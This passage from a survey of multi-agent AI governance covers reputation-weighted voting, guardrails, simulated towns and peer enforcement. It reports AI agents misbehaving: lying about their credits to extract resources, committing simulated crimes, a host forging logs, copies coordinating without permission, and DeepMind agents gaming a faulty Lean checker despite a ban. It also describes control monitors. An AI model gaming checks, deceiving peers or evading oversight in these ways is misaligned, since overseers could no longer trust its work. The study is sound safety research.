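This gives the strong agent a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so the group uses reputation in its place. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- Past accuracy predicts present accuracy.
- The record is honest.
- Competence carries over from the tasks in the record to the task at hand.

If these premises are false, the formula can give one agent too much weight. An agent with an apparent accuracy of 99% gets a weight of 4.6, enough to outvote eleven agents that are each right 60% of the time, even if the 99% is out of date or was bought.

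The ERC-8004 study is strong evidence against assuming that reputation records in an open market are honest. A company that logs its own agents' test results can trust its records much more, because strangers can't write to the log. But even an honest log covers past work, often on tasks different from the current one.

### Three trusted agents against seven correct ones

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, use a school maths problem to show how past accuracy can mislead. Ten agents must find the centre of the circle

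$$x^2 - 6x + y^2 + 2y = 9.$$

Completing the squares gives $(x-3)^2 + (y+1)^2 = 19$, so the centre is $(3,-1)$. In this hypothetical vote, seven agents give the right answer. The other three, having built up excellent reputations, deliberately answer $(3,1)$. If each of the three has a weight of 0.9 and each of the seven has 0.3, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1. With equal weights, the right answer would have won by 7 to 3.

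MiniRep combines answers by starting from such historical weights and adjusting them based on what each agent has just submitted. It gives every answer a quality score, based partly on how well the answer agrees with those of agents that run on other models. The rest of the score is a small language model's estimate of whether the answer is correct, made from the problem and the answer. This model has 1.5 billion parameters. A separate program looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that the other agents already agree.

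If an agent has historical weight $h$, its answer has quality $q$, the median quality is $\tilde q$ and the risk penalty is $r$, its new weight is

$$h\,e^{3(q-\tilde q)-8r},$$

with further cuts for answers that the method blocks and for agents it has recently caught. Suppose the three wrong answers have quality scores 0.5 below the median and show no sign of manipulation. Each of those agents' weights falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the right answer wins by 2.1 to 0.6. The attackers' reputations still count, but they no longer decide the result.

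MiniRep also limits the influence of agents that run on the same model. A group of $m$ copies can have at most

$$1 + 0.15(\sqrt{m}-1)$$

times the weight of its strongest member. Three equal copies therefore count as 1.11 agents. This deals with some of the shared errors that make copies poor independent voters, but it discounts correct copies just as heavily, so a right answer needs support from several models. The group also has to know which model each agent runs on. An owner that misreports this can get around the cap.

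Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with ten agents on 100 hard problems from the MATH collection. In the attacked runs, three of the agents were malicious. They varied the mix of models, which agents were malicious and the type of attack. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Equal vote of all ten | 59.25 | 43.75 |
| Equal vote of seven chosen at random | 56.25 | 43.48 |
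| Beta reputation | 55.25 | 54.37 |
| EigenTrust | 56.00 | 42.01 |
| MiniRep | 66.75 | 61.95 |

Without attackers, weighting agents by their past performance did not help. Beta reputation and EigenTrust both did worse than an equal vote of all ten and about as well as choosing seven agents at random. Three other methods based on past performance also did worse than the equal vote. Under attack, Beta reputation was about 11 points better than an equal vote. This suggests that a record is more useful for spotting agents that persistently give bad answers than for ranking honest ones, though the records here came from the small model's estimates and not from an answer key. (EigenTrust had little chance to show its strengths, because the agents didn't rate one another.)

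MiniRep is the most accurate method in both columns, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that accuracy comes from reputation. All the methods that kept records received the small model's judgements after each decision, but MiniRep could also use them before it. A fairer test would add a version of MiniRep that checks current answers and ignores past ones. MiniRep also lost more accuracy under attack than Beta reputation did (4.8 points against 0.9), so its lead comes more from its high accuracy without an attack than from greater resistance.

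On the maths problems, MiniRep's small model gave a low rating to 98% of malicious answers, but also to about 45% of the others, some of which were wrong anyway. The combined detector flagged only about 35% of malicious answers. MiniRep can still cut a poor answer's weight without deciding whether the agent meant harm, which is also a sensible way to handle honest mistakes.

The results on other tasks were mixed. On programming problems without attackers, MiniRep scored 77.75%, compared with 79.5% for an equal vote. Under attack, it beat the best rival by only 0.2 points. In eight tests on these problems, the attackers built good reputations over 30 tasks before attacking. MiniRep beat the best rival in five of these tests and tied in two. On the maths problems, MiniRep did no better than Beta reputation when all the agents ran on weaker models. Zhang and colleagues ran no rounds of debate,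 so the malicious agents had no chance to persuade the others.

### Reputation for one skill used in another

Competence at one kind of task may not carry over to another. Xia and Wang examined published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. Each agent paired one of four ways of organising its work with one of four models from the GPT-4 period. The best agent was different for phone, payment and music tasks.

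Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record gave an average score of 0.743. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 0.784. Knowing the best agent for each task in advance would have raised it to 0.933. On a harder set of tasks, choosing by app gained only 0.010.

An agent's overall reputation was therefore a decent guide in this case, and separate records for each skill improved on it slightly. Even that gain may be partly luck, because each app's best agent was chosen from the same results used to measure the gain. Xia and Wang expect larger gains in markets with more specialised agents. This is plausible, but their data come from general-purpose agents with similar strengths and weaknesses.

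Separate records also divide the evidence into small piles. An agent might have completed hundreds of tasks but only two of the kind a buyer needs. One remedy is to borrow evidence from related skills at a discount. If $n_j$ is the number of tasks an agent has done in skill $j$, $o_j$ is its average score there and $\beta$ is the discount, its estimated score in skill $k$ is

$$\hat\tau_k = \frac{n_k o_k + \beta\sum_{j\ne k} n_j o_j}{n_k + \beta\sum_{j\ne k} n_j},$$

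where the sums cover only related skills. Suppose an agent averages 0.5 on two phone tasks and 0.9 on twenty note-taking tasks. With $\beta = 0.1$, the notes count as two phone tasks and the estimate is 0.7. In simulations with very different agents and only one task per skill, borrowing reduced the loss from choosing the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best.

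Unfortunately, borrowing lets an attacker earn a reputation where it is easy and spend it elsewhere. Suppose an agent has done $B$ note-taking tasks perfectly and no phone tasks. Its estimated phone score is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{phone}} = \frac{\beta B \times 1}{\beta B} = 1.$$

The discount and the number of tasks cancel, so one perfectly completed note-taking task is enough for a perfect phone score. When Xia and Wang added an attacker that exploited this to the AppWorld data, the program that assigned tasks sent it the phone work, and the loss rose from 0 to 0.94. Limiting how much easy work an agent could count made no difference. Restricting borrowing to correlated skills didn't help either, because note-taking and phone tasks were correlated.

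A simple rule brought the loss from this attack back to zero. Under the rule, an agent that has never attempted the target skill cannot borrow any evidence for it. This also means that an honest agent gets no credit for closely related experience until somebody lets it try the skill.

Xia and Wang acknowledge that an attacker can still get around the rule. Under the formula, an agent that fails one phone task and completes 24 note-taking tasks perfectly has an estimated phone score of 2.4/3.4, or 0.71. With 100 perfect note-taking tasks instead of 24, the estimate rises to 0.91. The rule would be safer if it required several direct attempts, or if borrowed evidence could never outweigh direct evidence. Either change would again make it harder for newcomers to get started.

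All of this assumes that a program can check whether each task succeeded. In an open market where clients supply the ratings, an attacker could fake the direct evidence too.

### Sealed ballots and the Deliberative Curation protocol

Johnson's protocol applies weighted votes to a knowledge base that many agents write and review. An agent proposes an entry, and the entry goes in automatically if no eligible agent objects within a few hours. An objection starts a period of discussion followed by a vote. Each reviewer votes for or against the entry or abstains, and chooses a reason from a fixed list, such as "well-sourced" or "redundant". The result is

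$$V = \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1, 0 or −1 and $w_i$ is a weight that combines the reviewer's Beta and EigenTrust scores, within fixed limits. A high total accepts the entry and a low one rejects it. If the total is in between, a trusted agent decides, mainly by judging whether the process was fair, and anyone still dissatisfied can take the case to a human administrator.

Reviewers do not see one another's votes until voting closes. An owner can achieve this by having a trusted program hold the votes. Where no such program exists, the agents can use commit-reveal voting:

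1. Each agent chooses a vote and a long random number.
2. It runs both through a hash function, which turns them into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse, and publishes the code.
3. When every code is in, or the deadline has passed, the agents publish their votes and random numbers.
4. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that an agent has not changed its vote.

The random number matters because there are only three possible votes. Without it, an agent could compute the code for each vote and see which one matched. The procedure can't stop agents from agreeing on their votes beforehand. It also needs a rule for agents that refuse to reveal their votes, since an agent might stay silent if it sees the count heading toward a result it doesn't want.

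To test the protocol, Johnson simulated 100 agents reviewing 1,000 entries, half of them good. The agents were simple programs, not language models, and came in seven types: honest, lazy, malicious, broken, strategic, sycophantic (copying the voter with the highest reputation) and adaptive (building trust and then exploiting it). In the moderate scenario 40 agents were honest, and in the harder one 25 were. The table gives precision, the share of accepted entries that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

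| Version | Moderate | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Equal majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Protocol without sealed votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Protocol without reputation | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Weighted vote without deliberation | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Accepting everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

Sealing the votes added more than 8 percentage points in both scenarios, the largest effect of any single part. Reputation added 3.2 points in the moderate scenario and 6.9 in the harder one. Without sealed votes, the weighted system did worse than an equal majority vote. One likely reason is that when ballots are open, the sycophants copy the most reputable voter, who then controls several votes in addition to their own, heavier one. Groups that weight votes by reputation therefore have more reason than others to seal them.

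Johnson programmed a tenth of the agents to copy a visible vote, so hiding the votes was bound to help, and the 8-point gain is not an estimate of what language-model agents would gain. The conformity experiments described earlier give good reason to expect that hiding votes would also help real models, but the size of the benefit will depend on how often those models copy and which agents they copy.

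Much of the protocol remains untested. The simulation left out the automatic acceptance of uncontested entries, the final decision by a trusted agent and the system for attracting reviewers. It modelled deliberation only as an increase in the accuracy of participating agents, and still found no significant benefit. Johnson reports that no agent ever triggered a formal penalty or reached the limit on disputes. The claim about penalties is hard to reconcile with the paper's tables, which list 3 to 7% of honest and broken agents as wrongly penalised.

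Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate notes that add context to posts. The protocol matched the official decision on 98.9% of 1,670 notes, and a majority vote with equal weights matched it on 99.1%. Reputation seemed to help slightly when a note had few ratings and to hurt when it had more than 200. The gain on notes with few ratings was about three notes out of 198, which is weak evidence. The harm on heavily rated notes makes sense, because a large group of independent raters needs little help from weighting.

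### Rewarding agents for agreeing with the majority

A knowledge base rarely has known correct answers to check votes against, so Johnson's protocol raises an agent's reputation when its vote matches the weighted majority and lowers it otherwise. The majority therefore determines which agents have the most weight in later votes.

This works well if the majority is usually right. Honest agents gain weight, which improves group decisions, and the better decisions give honest agents still more weight. But the same process can strengthen a majority that is wrong. Suppose four of the five agents that maintain the company website overlook employees who lose access because of a change, and the fifth agent sees the problem. If the fifth agent is outvoted on twenty such changes, its Beta score falls from 0.5 to 1/22, or about 0.05, while the others' scores rise to about 0.95. The only agent that was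 right then has almost no influence.

Johnson acknowledges that the argument is circular, since it assumes that honest agents hold most of the weight to show that they will keep it. The simulation doesn't settle the question either, because it assumed that honest agents vote according to each entry's true quality and share no blind spots. That assumption is least safe when the agents all run on the same model.

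As a partial remedy, the protocol takes reputation from every agent that approved an entry if a later dispute overturns it. However, only agents with high scores can file a dispute, so an agent that lost reputation by dissenting may also have lost the right to challenge the decision. The dispute then goes to new reviewers, who may share the original reviewers' mistake. A jury chosen for its members' high scores could be captured in the same way.

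MiniRep has a milder form of this problem. It scores agents partly on agreement with the others, though it treats copies of one model as a single source and also uses its small checking model. Agents would still earn good reputations for a mistake shared by several different models and the checker.

Some methods try to reward honest answers without relying on an answer key or simple agreement. In the "surprisingly popular" method, each voter also predicts how the others will vote, and the answer that gets more votes than predicted wins. An informed minority can win if it knows that most others will get the question wrong. Johnson calls such methods a promising addition but warns that they rely on assumptions about what voters believe about one another, which may not hold for language models trained on much the same text.

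Reputation should be based on events outside the group wherever possible, because that is safer. In the website example, the fifth agent should gain reputation for its warnings when a test shows that a removed employee can still open a page, or when the company has to undo the change after a leak. Such evidence arrives late and covers only some decisions. The owner can get more of it by checking a random sample of decisions by hand, including unanimous ones, since agents with a shared blind spot may all miss the same problem.

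## Guardrails on what agents may do to one another

Voting rules and reputation scores help a group of agents choose well, but they don't stop it from choosing something harmful. A guardrail blocks some options regardless of how the agents vote. Whoever installs the guardrail can often switch it off, so its value to an agent's owner depends on where it is installed.

### Three places for a guardrail

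*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) distinguishes three places where guardrails can be put. The first is in the model, through training that makes it less likely to do certain things. The second is around a single agent, where its owner can use instructions, a sandbox (a closed-off environment) or a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. The third is the interaction point, where an agent's action affects another agent or something they share.

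The difference matters most when the agents have different owners, such as the two companies that share code, one with customers who want fast pages and the other storing medical records.

| Place | Example | Who controls it | What it does for the medical company |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | Training makes the other company's agent reluctant to expose private pages | The model's developer | Helps if the training works, but the medical company can't easily check which model is running |
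| Around one agent | A monitor blocks risky tool calls by the other company's agent | The other company | Helps only while the other company leaves the monitor on |
| Where agents interact | The code store rejects any change to access rights that lacks both companies' approval | Whoever runs the code store | Works whatever model or instructions the other agent has, if the code store is honest |

The medical company can also monitor its own agent. That protects it from its own agent's mistakes, but does nothing about anyone else's.

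### Whether well-behaved members make a well-behaved group

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten sail on and come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

Bariach and Law claim that any shared environment will contain some agents with different values or none, and that restraint puts well-behaved agents at a disadvantage against them. They also claim that a collective may not be aligned even if every agent in it is, because interactions between agents produce behaviour that nobody can predict from the agents individually.

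The boats are an imperfect analogy for the first claim. A captain with an empty hold may decide to sail on next time, whereas a loss doesn't by itself change an AI model's weights. But the model's owner may replace it with a less scrupulous one, so the competitive pressure acts mainly on owners.

One reply is that training and monitoring individual agents still removes much of the harm. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite several results that support this, although they argue for guardrails elsewhere. In summer 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found copies of one model coordinating without permission during a cybersecurity test. When researchers replayed the situation, that model began the attack 83% of the time, while newer Claude models did so 0 to 13% of the time. Extra training on documents about how a model should behave cut a measure of misalignment in one open model from 54% to 7%. In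 another experiment, software around an agent resampled suspicious actions and passed critical ones to a trusted model. This raised a safety score from 50% to 96%.

Bariach and Law concede part of this. They say that training safe agents is essential and that an ecosystem of safer agents is likely to be safer overall. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, also accepts that a single model's conduct matters, but calls this too narrow a question once agents from different organisations interact.

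The reply is strongest when one owner chooses all the agents. In an open market, training ninety boats does not restrain the other ten. Individual defences also tend to fail against deliberate attacks. In one test that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite, attackers bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Emergence World, a town with rules and no police

The company Emergence AI built a simulated town that shows how much agents' behavior depends on the model. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting resources. With more than 120 tools, the agents could move, talk, work, vote and write laws, but also punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings. The rules forbade violence, theft, arson and deception, but nothing enforced them. Each run lasted 15 days,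 and agents had to keep earning energy to stay alive.

The table combines the paper's results with crime counts from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post on Emergence AI's website. A confirmed deception is a false statement that the researchers could check against the town's records.

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
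| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The Grok agents were all dead within about four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the logs and concluded that the agents seem to have died from lack of energy rather than violence. The Gemini town had about as many crimes per day as the Grok town (roughly 46) and lost nobody. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but died within a week because they neglected to keep themselves alive.

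The mixed town is the most relevant to Bariach and Law's argument. Emergence AI's post reports that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft in mixed company, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence for this is thin. The paper counts three violations by the town's two Claude agents in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. A much larger change went the other way. Violations made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to particular agents in the mixed town. (The post's figure of 352 may rest on a broader definition of crime.)

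The agents around it may well affect how an agent behaves, but in these runs its own model made a bigger difference, which supports the case for training. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town and make no causal claims about the models. They also used each company's cheaper models, so the table is a poor guide to how the strongest models would behave.

### Refusing an action and punishing it

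Prevention stops an action before it takes effect, as when the code store refuses a merge. Deterrence lets the action happen and punishes it afterwards, so that breaking the rule costs more than it gains. Suppose a breach brings a gain $g$, others report it with probability $r$, a report leads to proof with probability $c$, and the penalty is $s$. Deterrence then requires

$$r\,c\,s > g.$$

In a version of the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues built, an agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if somebody proved it. Agents reported about a third of crimes. The expected penalty was therefore about 69 points if every reported crime was proved, and about 34 if 48.6% were, which is the rate for intimidation in New South Wales. Both are less than the 80 points gained. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, agents would have to report more than 38% of crimes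 if proof were certain, or more than 78% at the New South Wales rate.

This calculation assumes that the agent weighs future penalties, which a language-model agent may not do. A past penalty can affect its next action only if its context includes a record of that penalty. The record will be missing if the software has cleared the context or the agent never looks it up in memory. An agent can also read the record and continue as before if its instructions give it no reason to avoid penalties.

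An owner can put a standing warning about punishments in the agent's prompt, so that the agent sees it before every decision and doesn't have to remember past punishments. The warning then deters the agent, and the punishments serve only to keep the warning true. Fines on owners also don't depend on the agent's memory, and neither do penalties that limit what an agent can do next, such as expulsion, even when agents vote to impose them on one another.

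### Four studies of prevention and deterrence

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared the two approaches in four studies with 79 main runs. They have a stake in the results because two of the three researchers designed CoordX, the protocol the studies test, and all three designed its accompanying rule system. To limit the influence of that stake, they fixed their hypotheses and methods before the main runs of each study, reported every run and released the code and data.

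Emergence AI has not published the engine behind its town, so the researchers rebuilt it from the released prompts, rules and logs. Their version had ten agents and 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. All the agents ran on the same Grok model, which they chose as a hard case. Before the main runs, the researchers adjusted the town until it turned violent, partly by making crime more profitable.

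In CoordX, each tool call becomes a signed entry in a shared record. A short document called a type sets the rules for valid entries, and the software blocks any call that breaks them. The strictest type blocked all four crime tools (punching, intimidating, stealing and arson).

Across the four studies, CoordX refused 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs and let none through. This follows from its design, which always rejects four named tools. The agents' reactions are more informative. Blocked agents kept trying, and when a looser type allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching. A rule therefore has to cover the substitutes for a harmful action as well as the action itself. Preventing crime also didn't guarantee that the town survived. In the first study, one of the three strict runs ended with only three agents alive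 because the others had run out of energy. Signing every action without enforcing any rule made no meaningful difference to crime.

The second study compared prevention with two versions of deterrence. In one, a report led to proof about as often as similar reports do in New South Wales. In the other, the signed record proved every report of a real crime. The table totals five runs of each kind. Anchor is the agent that committed most of the crimes.

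| Rules | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deterrence appears to have failed completely, but agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. In the third study they could report from anywhere, and reporting rose to about a third of crimes. Agents then committed 118 crimes with the signed record and 154 without it, and the run with the record had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs. The signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for reports that relied on witnesses.

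The gap between 92% and 42% results largely from the study's design. A witness report that matched a real crime succeeded at random, with a probability taken from Australian police statistics (30% for a punch, 6.5% for arson). The signed record proved every report that matched a crime. The figures therefore compare certain with uncertain proof and don't measure how well agents testify.

Punishment had no visible effect on the agents that received it. In the third study, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. With the signed record, the sanctioned agent committed another crime after 31 of 36 sanctions. Offenders also committed 32 crimes in that study against the agents that had reported them.

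Nearly all of this evidence concerns Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The sanctions failed more because of this motive than because Anchor forgot them, since the agents could read their sanctions. An agent instructed to start conflict is a severe and unusual test of deterrence.

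The other agents may have responded. In the second study, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with uncertain proof and 9 with certain proof. In the third, they committed 28 with uncertain proof and 11 with certain proof. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that the prompts described the enforcement honestly, so agents in the signed-record runs knew that "a reported crime is always proven". The decline could come from that sentence, from the proof itself or from both. There were also few runs, and their results varied a lot. Under identical rules, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123.

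In principle, deterrence might work on ordinary agents but fail on the worst one, which is a serious weakness when one agent can do most of the damage. When software can recognise an action in advance, refusing to carry it out is clearly safer than relying on deterrence.

Refusal can also block useful work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted text from steering an agent. It completed 77% of its test tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The town's strict type faced a simpler case, because its four forbidden tools were useful only for crime. Real tools are rarely so clear-cut, since an agent that deletes files may be tidying a project or destroying it.

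### When the host of the platform cheats

In the first three studies, everyone trusted a single honest program that checked every action. The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations and made one organisation, Org C, capable of cheating. In some runs Org C hosted the platform, so it ran the checks, held the only log and judged every report. In the other runs there was no host, so each organisation checked every action itself, and an action went ahead only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it.

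When the host was honest, no crimes occurred, the same result as with separate checks. A company that runs only its own agents therefore has little need for this kind of protocol.

Scripted code then made Org C cheat. As host, it let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. Over five runs, its agent Anchor committed all 71 crimes. Agents filed 42 complaints, and the host upheld none. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of which got an innocent agent punished. When the organisations checked for themselves, the same tricks produced no crimes and no false convictions.

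Hyland-Wood and colleagues had predicted that agents would either stop reporting to a dishonest host or retaliate. Instead, agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, none of which succeeded. Nobody proposed removing an agent that belonged to the cheating organisation. These agents, at least, did not notice or correct a corrupt institution.

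Every other organisation had to accept an action, so a dishonest one could have blocked legitimate work by refusing valid actions. The study did not cover this form of cheating, since Org C enforced the rules honestly against its rivals. The agents also had no means of attacking the protocol, which has not yet had an external security audit. Separate checks clearly protect against a host that forges or deletes records, but the study does not show whether they keep a group working when one member wants to obstruct it.

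### Commitments that an agent cannot break

Banning a tool outright is crude, because many actions are harmful only in some circumstances. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a more flexible form of prevention. Two parties write their agreement in a precise formal language. The agent doing the work must then attach to each tool call a proof that the call will keep the agreement. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent has no other way to reach whatever the contract protects.

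In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights away and obtain a visa. The contract has three conditions:

- Spending must never exceed €2,000, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agent tries to book a hotel that pays its agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists. The agent then requests a rating, which comes back as 5, too low for a booking. Later, the agent receives an email with an instruction to send the passport to a stranger's address. The Airlock blocks this too, without having to detect that the agent is biased or that the email is a trick. If the first night costs €900 and the agent then proposes a room for €1,200, the Airlock blocks the second booking because the total of €2,100 would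 be too high, though it would have allowed either booking alone. Once the trip is booked and the visa granted, the agent proves that the work is complete and collects its fee without needing the family's approval.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the checker and the Airlock work correctly and that the tool descriptions are accurate. Enforcement also can't fix a mistake in the contract. If the family forgot to require that the hotel be in the right city, a room in any city would satisfy the contract.

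Some conditions require judgement. For these, the contract names an expert in advance, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and the expert's verdict counts as true. In the travel contract, a model rates hotels from photographs and reviews, so a poor hotel with flattering photographs could get an 8, and the agent could then prove that booking it was acceptable.

### What a permitted message can do

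Software can check who sent a message, when, and in what form, but no formal rule can determine in general whether the message misleads, because that depends on how its readers will interpret it. Suppose the author of the change to the company website posts "all existing tests pass". The statement is true and the forum allows it, but it omits the fact the reviewers need, which is that none of the tests covers the case of a removed employee. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could still insult and mislead one another, or agree to act against a third agent, using only permitted calls, but they did not measure how often this happened.

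Akkil and colleagues also looked for deception, and they confirmed the most cases in the peaceful Claude town. In nearly all of them, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and would shut down unless they sent some, but the town's records showed that it still had credits. A system that monitored only for punches, thefts and fires would have found no problems in this town.

A second model can read the messages and flag those that look dishonest, but it may also flag honest ones. When Akkil and colleagues used such a model to search the logs, it flagged 28 messages in the mixed town, only 12 of which were deceptive. The mistakes included true reports of theft and arson that it had misclassified as fabrications. If the town had punished the sender of every flagged message, it would have punished witnesses for reporting crimes.

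Some lies are easier to deal with because the record contains the truth. The town could have displayed each agent's balance beside any request for credits, which would have made the false claims of poverty useless without anyone having to judge them. This doesn't work for lies about an agent's motives or about something only that agent has seen. For those, a group still depends on the models' honesty and on members who ask for evidence.

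### Harm that no agent sees as its job

A group can also do harm when no agent lies or takes a forbidden action. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found what their title states, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens and what prevents it. Their agents all worked for the same owner towards the same goal, so the experiments test Bariach and Law's second claim without any bad actors.

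In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that is fatal here if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them already brings the average to

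$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445$$

dollars. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept in return for lower costs.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

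Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, because the fault lay outside their assigned part. Keeping to an assigned task is usually good behaviour, but here it meant that no agent checked the whole program.

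The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team did, averaged over the five models. The last column estimates how much of each gain came from agents testing the program, discovering the harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
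| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work, setting out what the program had to achieve. The document hardly affected whether agents tested anything, and probably worked by making each of them more cautious. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable arrangement in both tasks, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap on the recommender. The gain from the group chat could be due to chance.

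Reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, or requiring coders to take their concerns to the manager. The successful lead had a duty that no other agent shared and the power to act on it.

The explanation is less certain than the remedy. A Claude model read the transcripts and recorded who had tested or fixed what. It knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgement, although its instructions required a quotation as evidence for each entry. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. The safety score also measures only one side of a trade-off, since a program that treated every patient would score 100%. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard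 because it shows what the model chooses when it sees the whole problem, but that choice isn't necessarily correct. All five models were Claude models.

Still, naming a safety lead takes little effort. For the company website, the owner could make one agent responsible for who can read confidential pages, and let it change any file to protect them. The lead agent could also write down, before work starts, that a removed employee must lose access at once. This written requirement is especially useful if all five agents run on one model, because the safety lead may then have the same blind spot as the agents it checks.

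## Agents that judge and sanction other agents

Software can refuse an action only if somebody foresaw it and wrote a rule that recognises it. Otherwise someone has to notice the breach afterwards, and in a large group of fast agents that will often be another agent. In peer enforcement, the members of a group detect and punish one another's breaches of its rules. It has five steps:

1. An agent notices that another agent has broken a rule.
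2. It reports the breach to the other members, or to whoever has the power to act.
3. One or more judges decide whether the report is true.
4. If it is, they impose a sanction, such as retracting the work, removing a right or expelling the agent.
5. The accused agent can appeal to different judges.

One agent working on the company website might see that another deleted a failing test to get its change merged. The first agent posts the old and new versions of the test file, and three other agents compare them. They reverse the change and suspend the offender's right to merge for a week. The offender might show on appeal that the owner had asked for the test to be removed.

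### A hundred provers and a faulty checker

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, agents took the first two steps without anyone asking them to. Paglieri and five colleagues posted a case study of the experiment on 3 September 2026, and tbreak describes the study. The 100 agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions but different mathematical personas. Their prompt presented them as peers at a scientific conference. They had to prove 71 conjectures, from easy exercises to open problems, in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of every proof the checker had accepted. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit.

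The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them, prover-theta, found that the checker compared each problem's wording with the original but not its meaning, so an agent could prove something trivial and get credit for a hard theorem. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the trick spread through the library, where agents looking for good technique found false proofs and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the checker had accepted "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems, or one every 48 seconds, compared with one every 92 seconds when the agents were working honestly.

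| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the prompt |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and tried to stop those who did |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

In *Import AI 472*, Clark lists the reasons agents switched to cheating. Some saw false proofs enter the library without penalty and concluded that the warning in the prompt was a bluff. Others had repeatedly lost problems to cheats who spent far less effort, because each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted proof.

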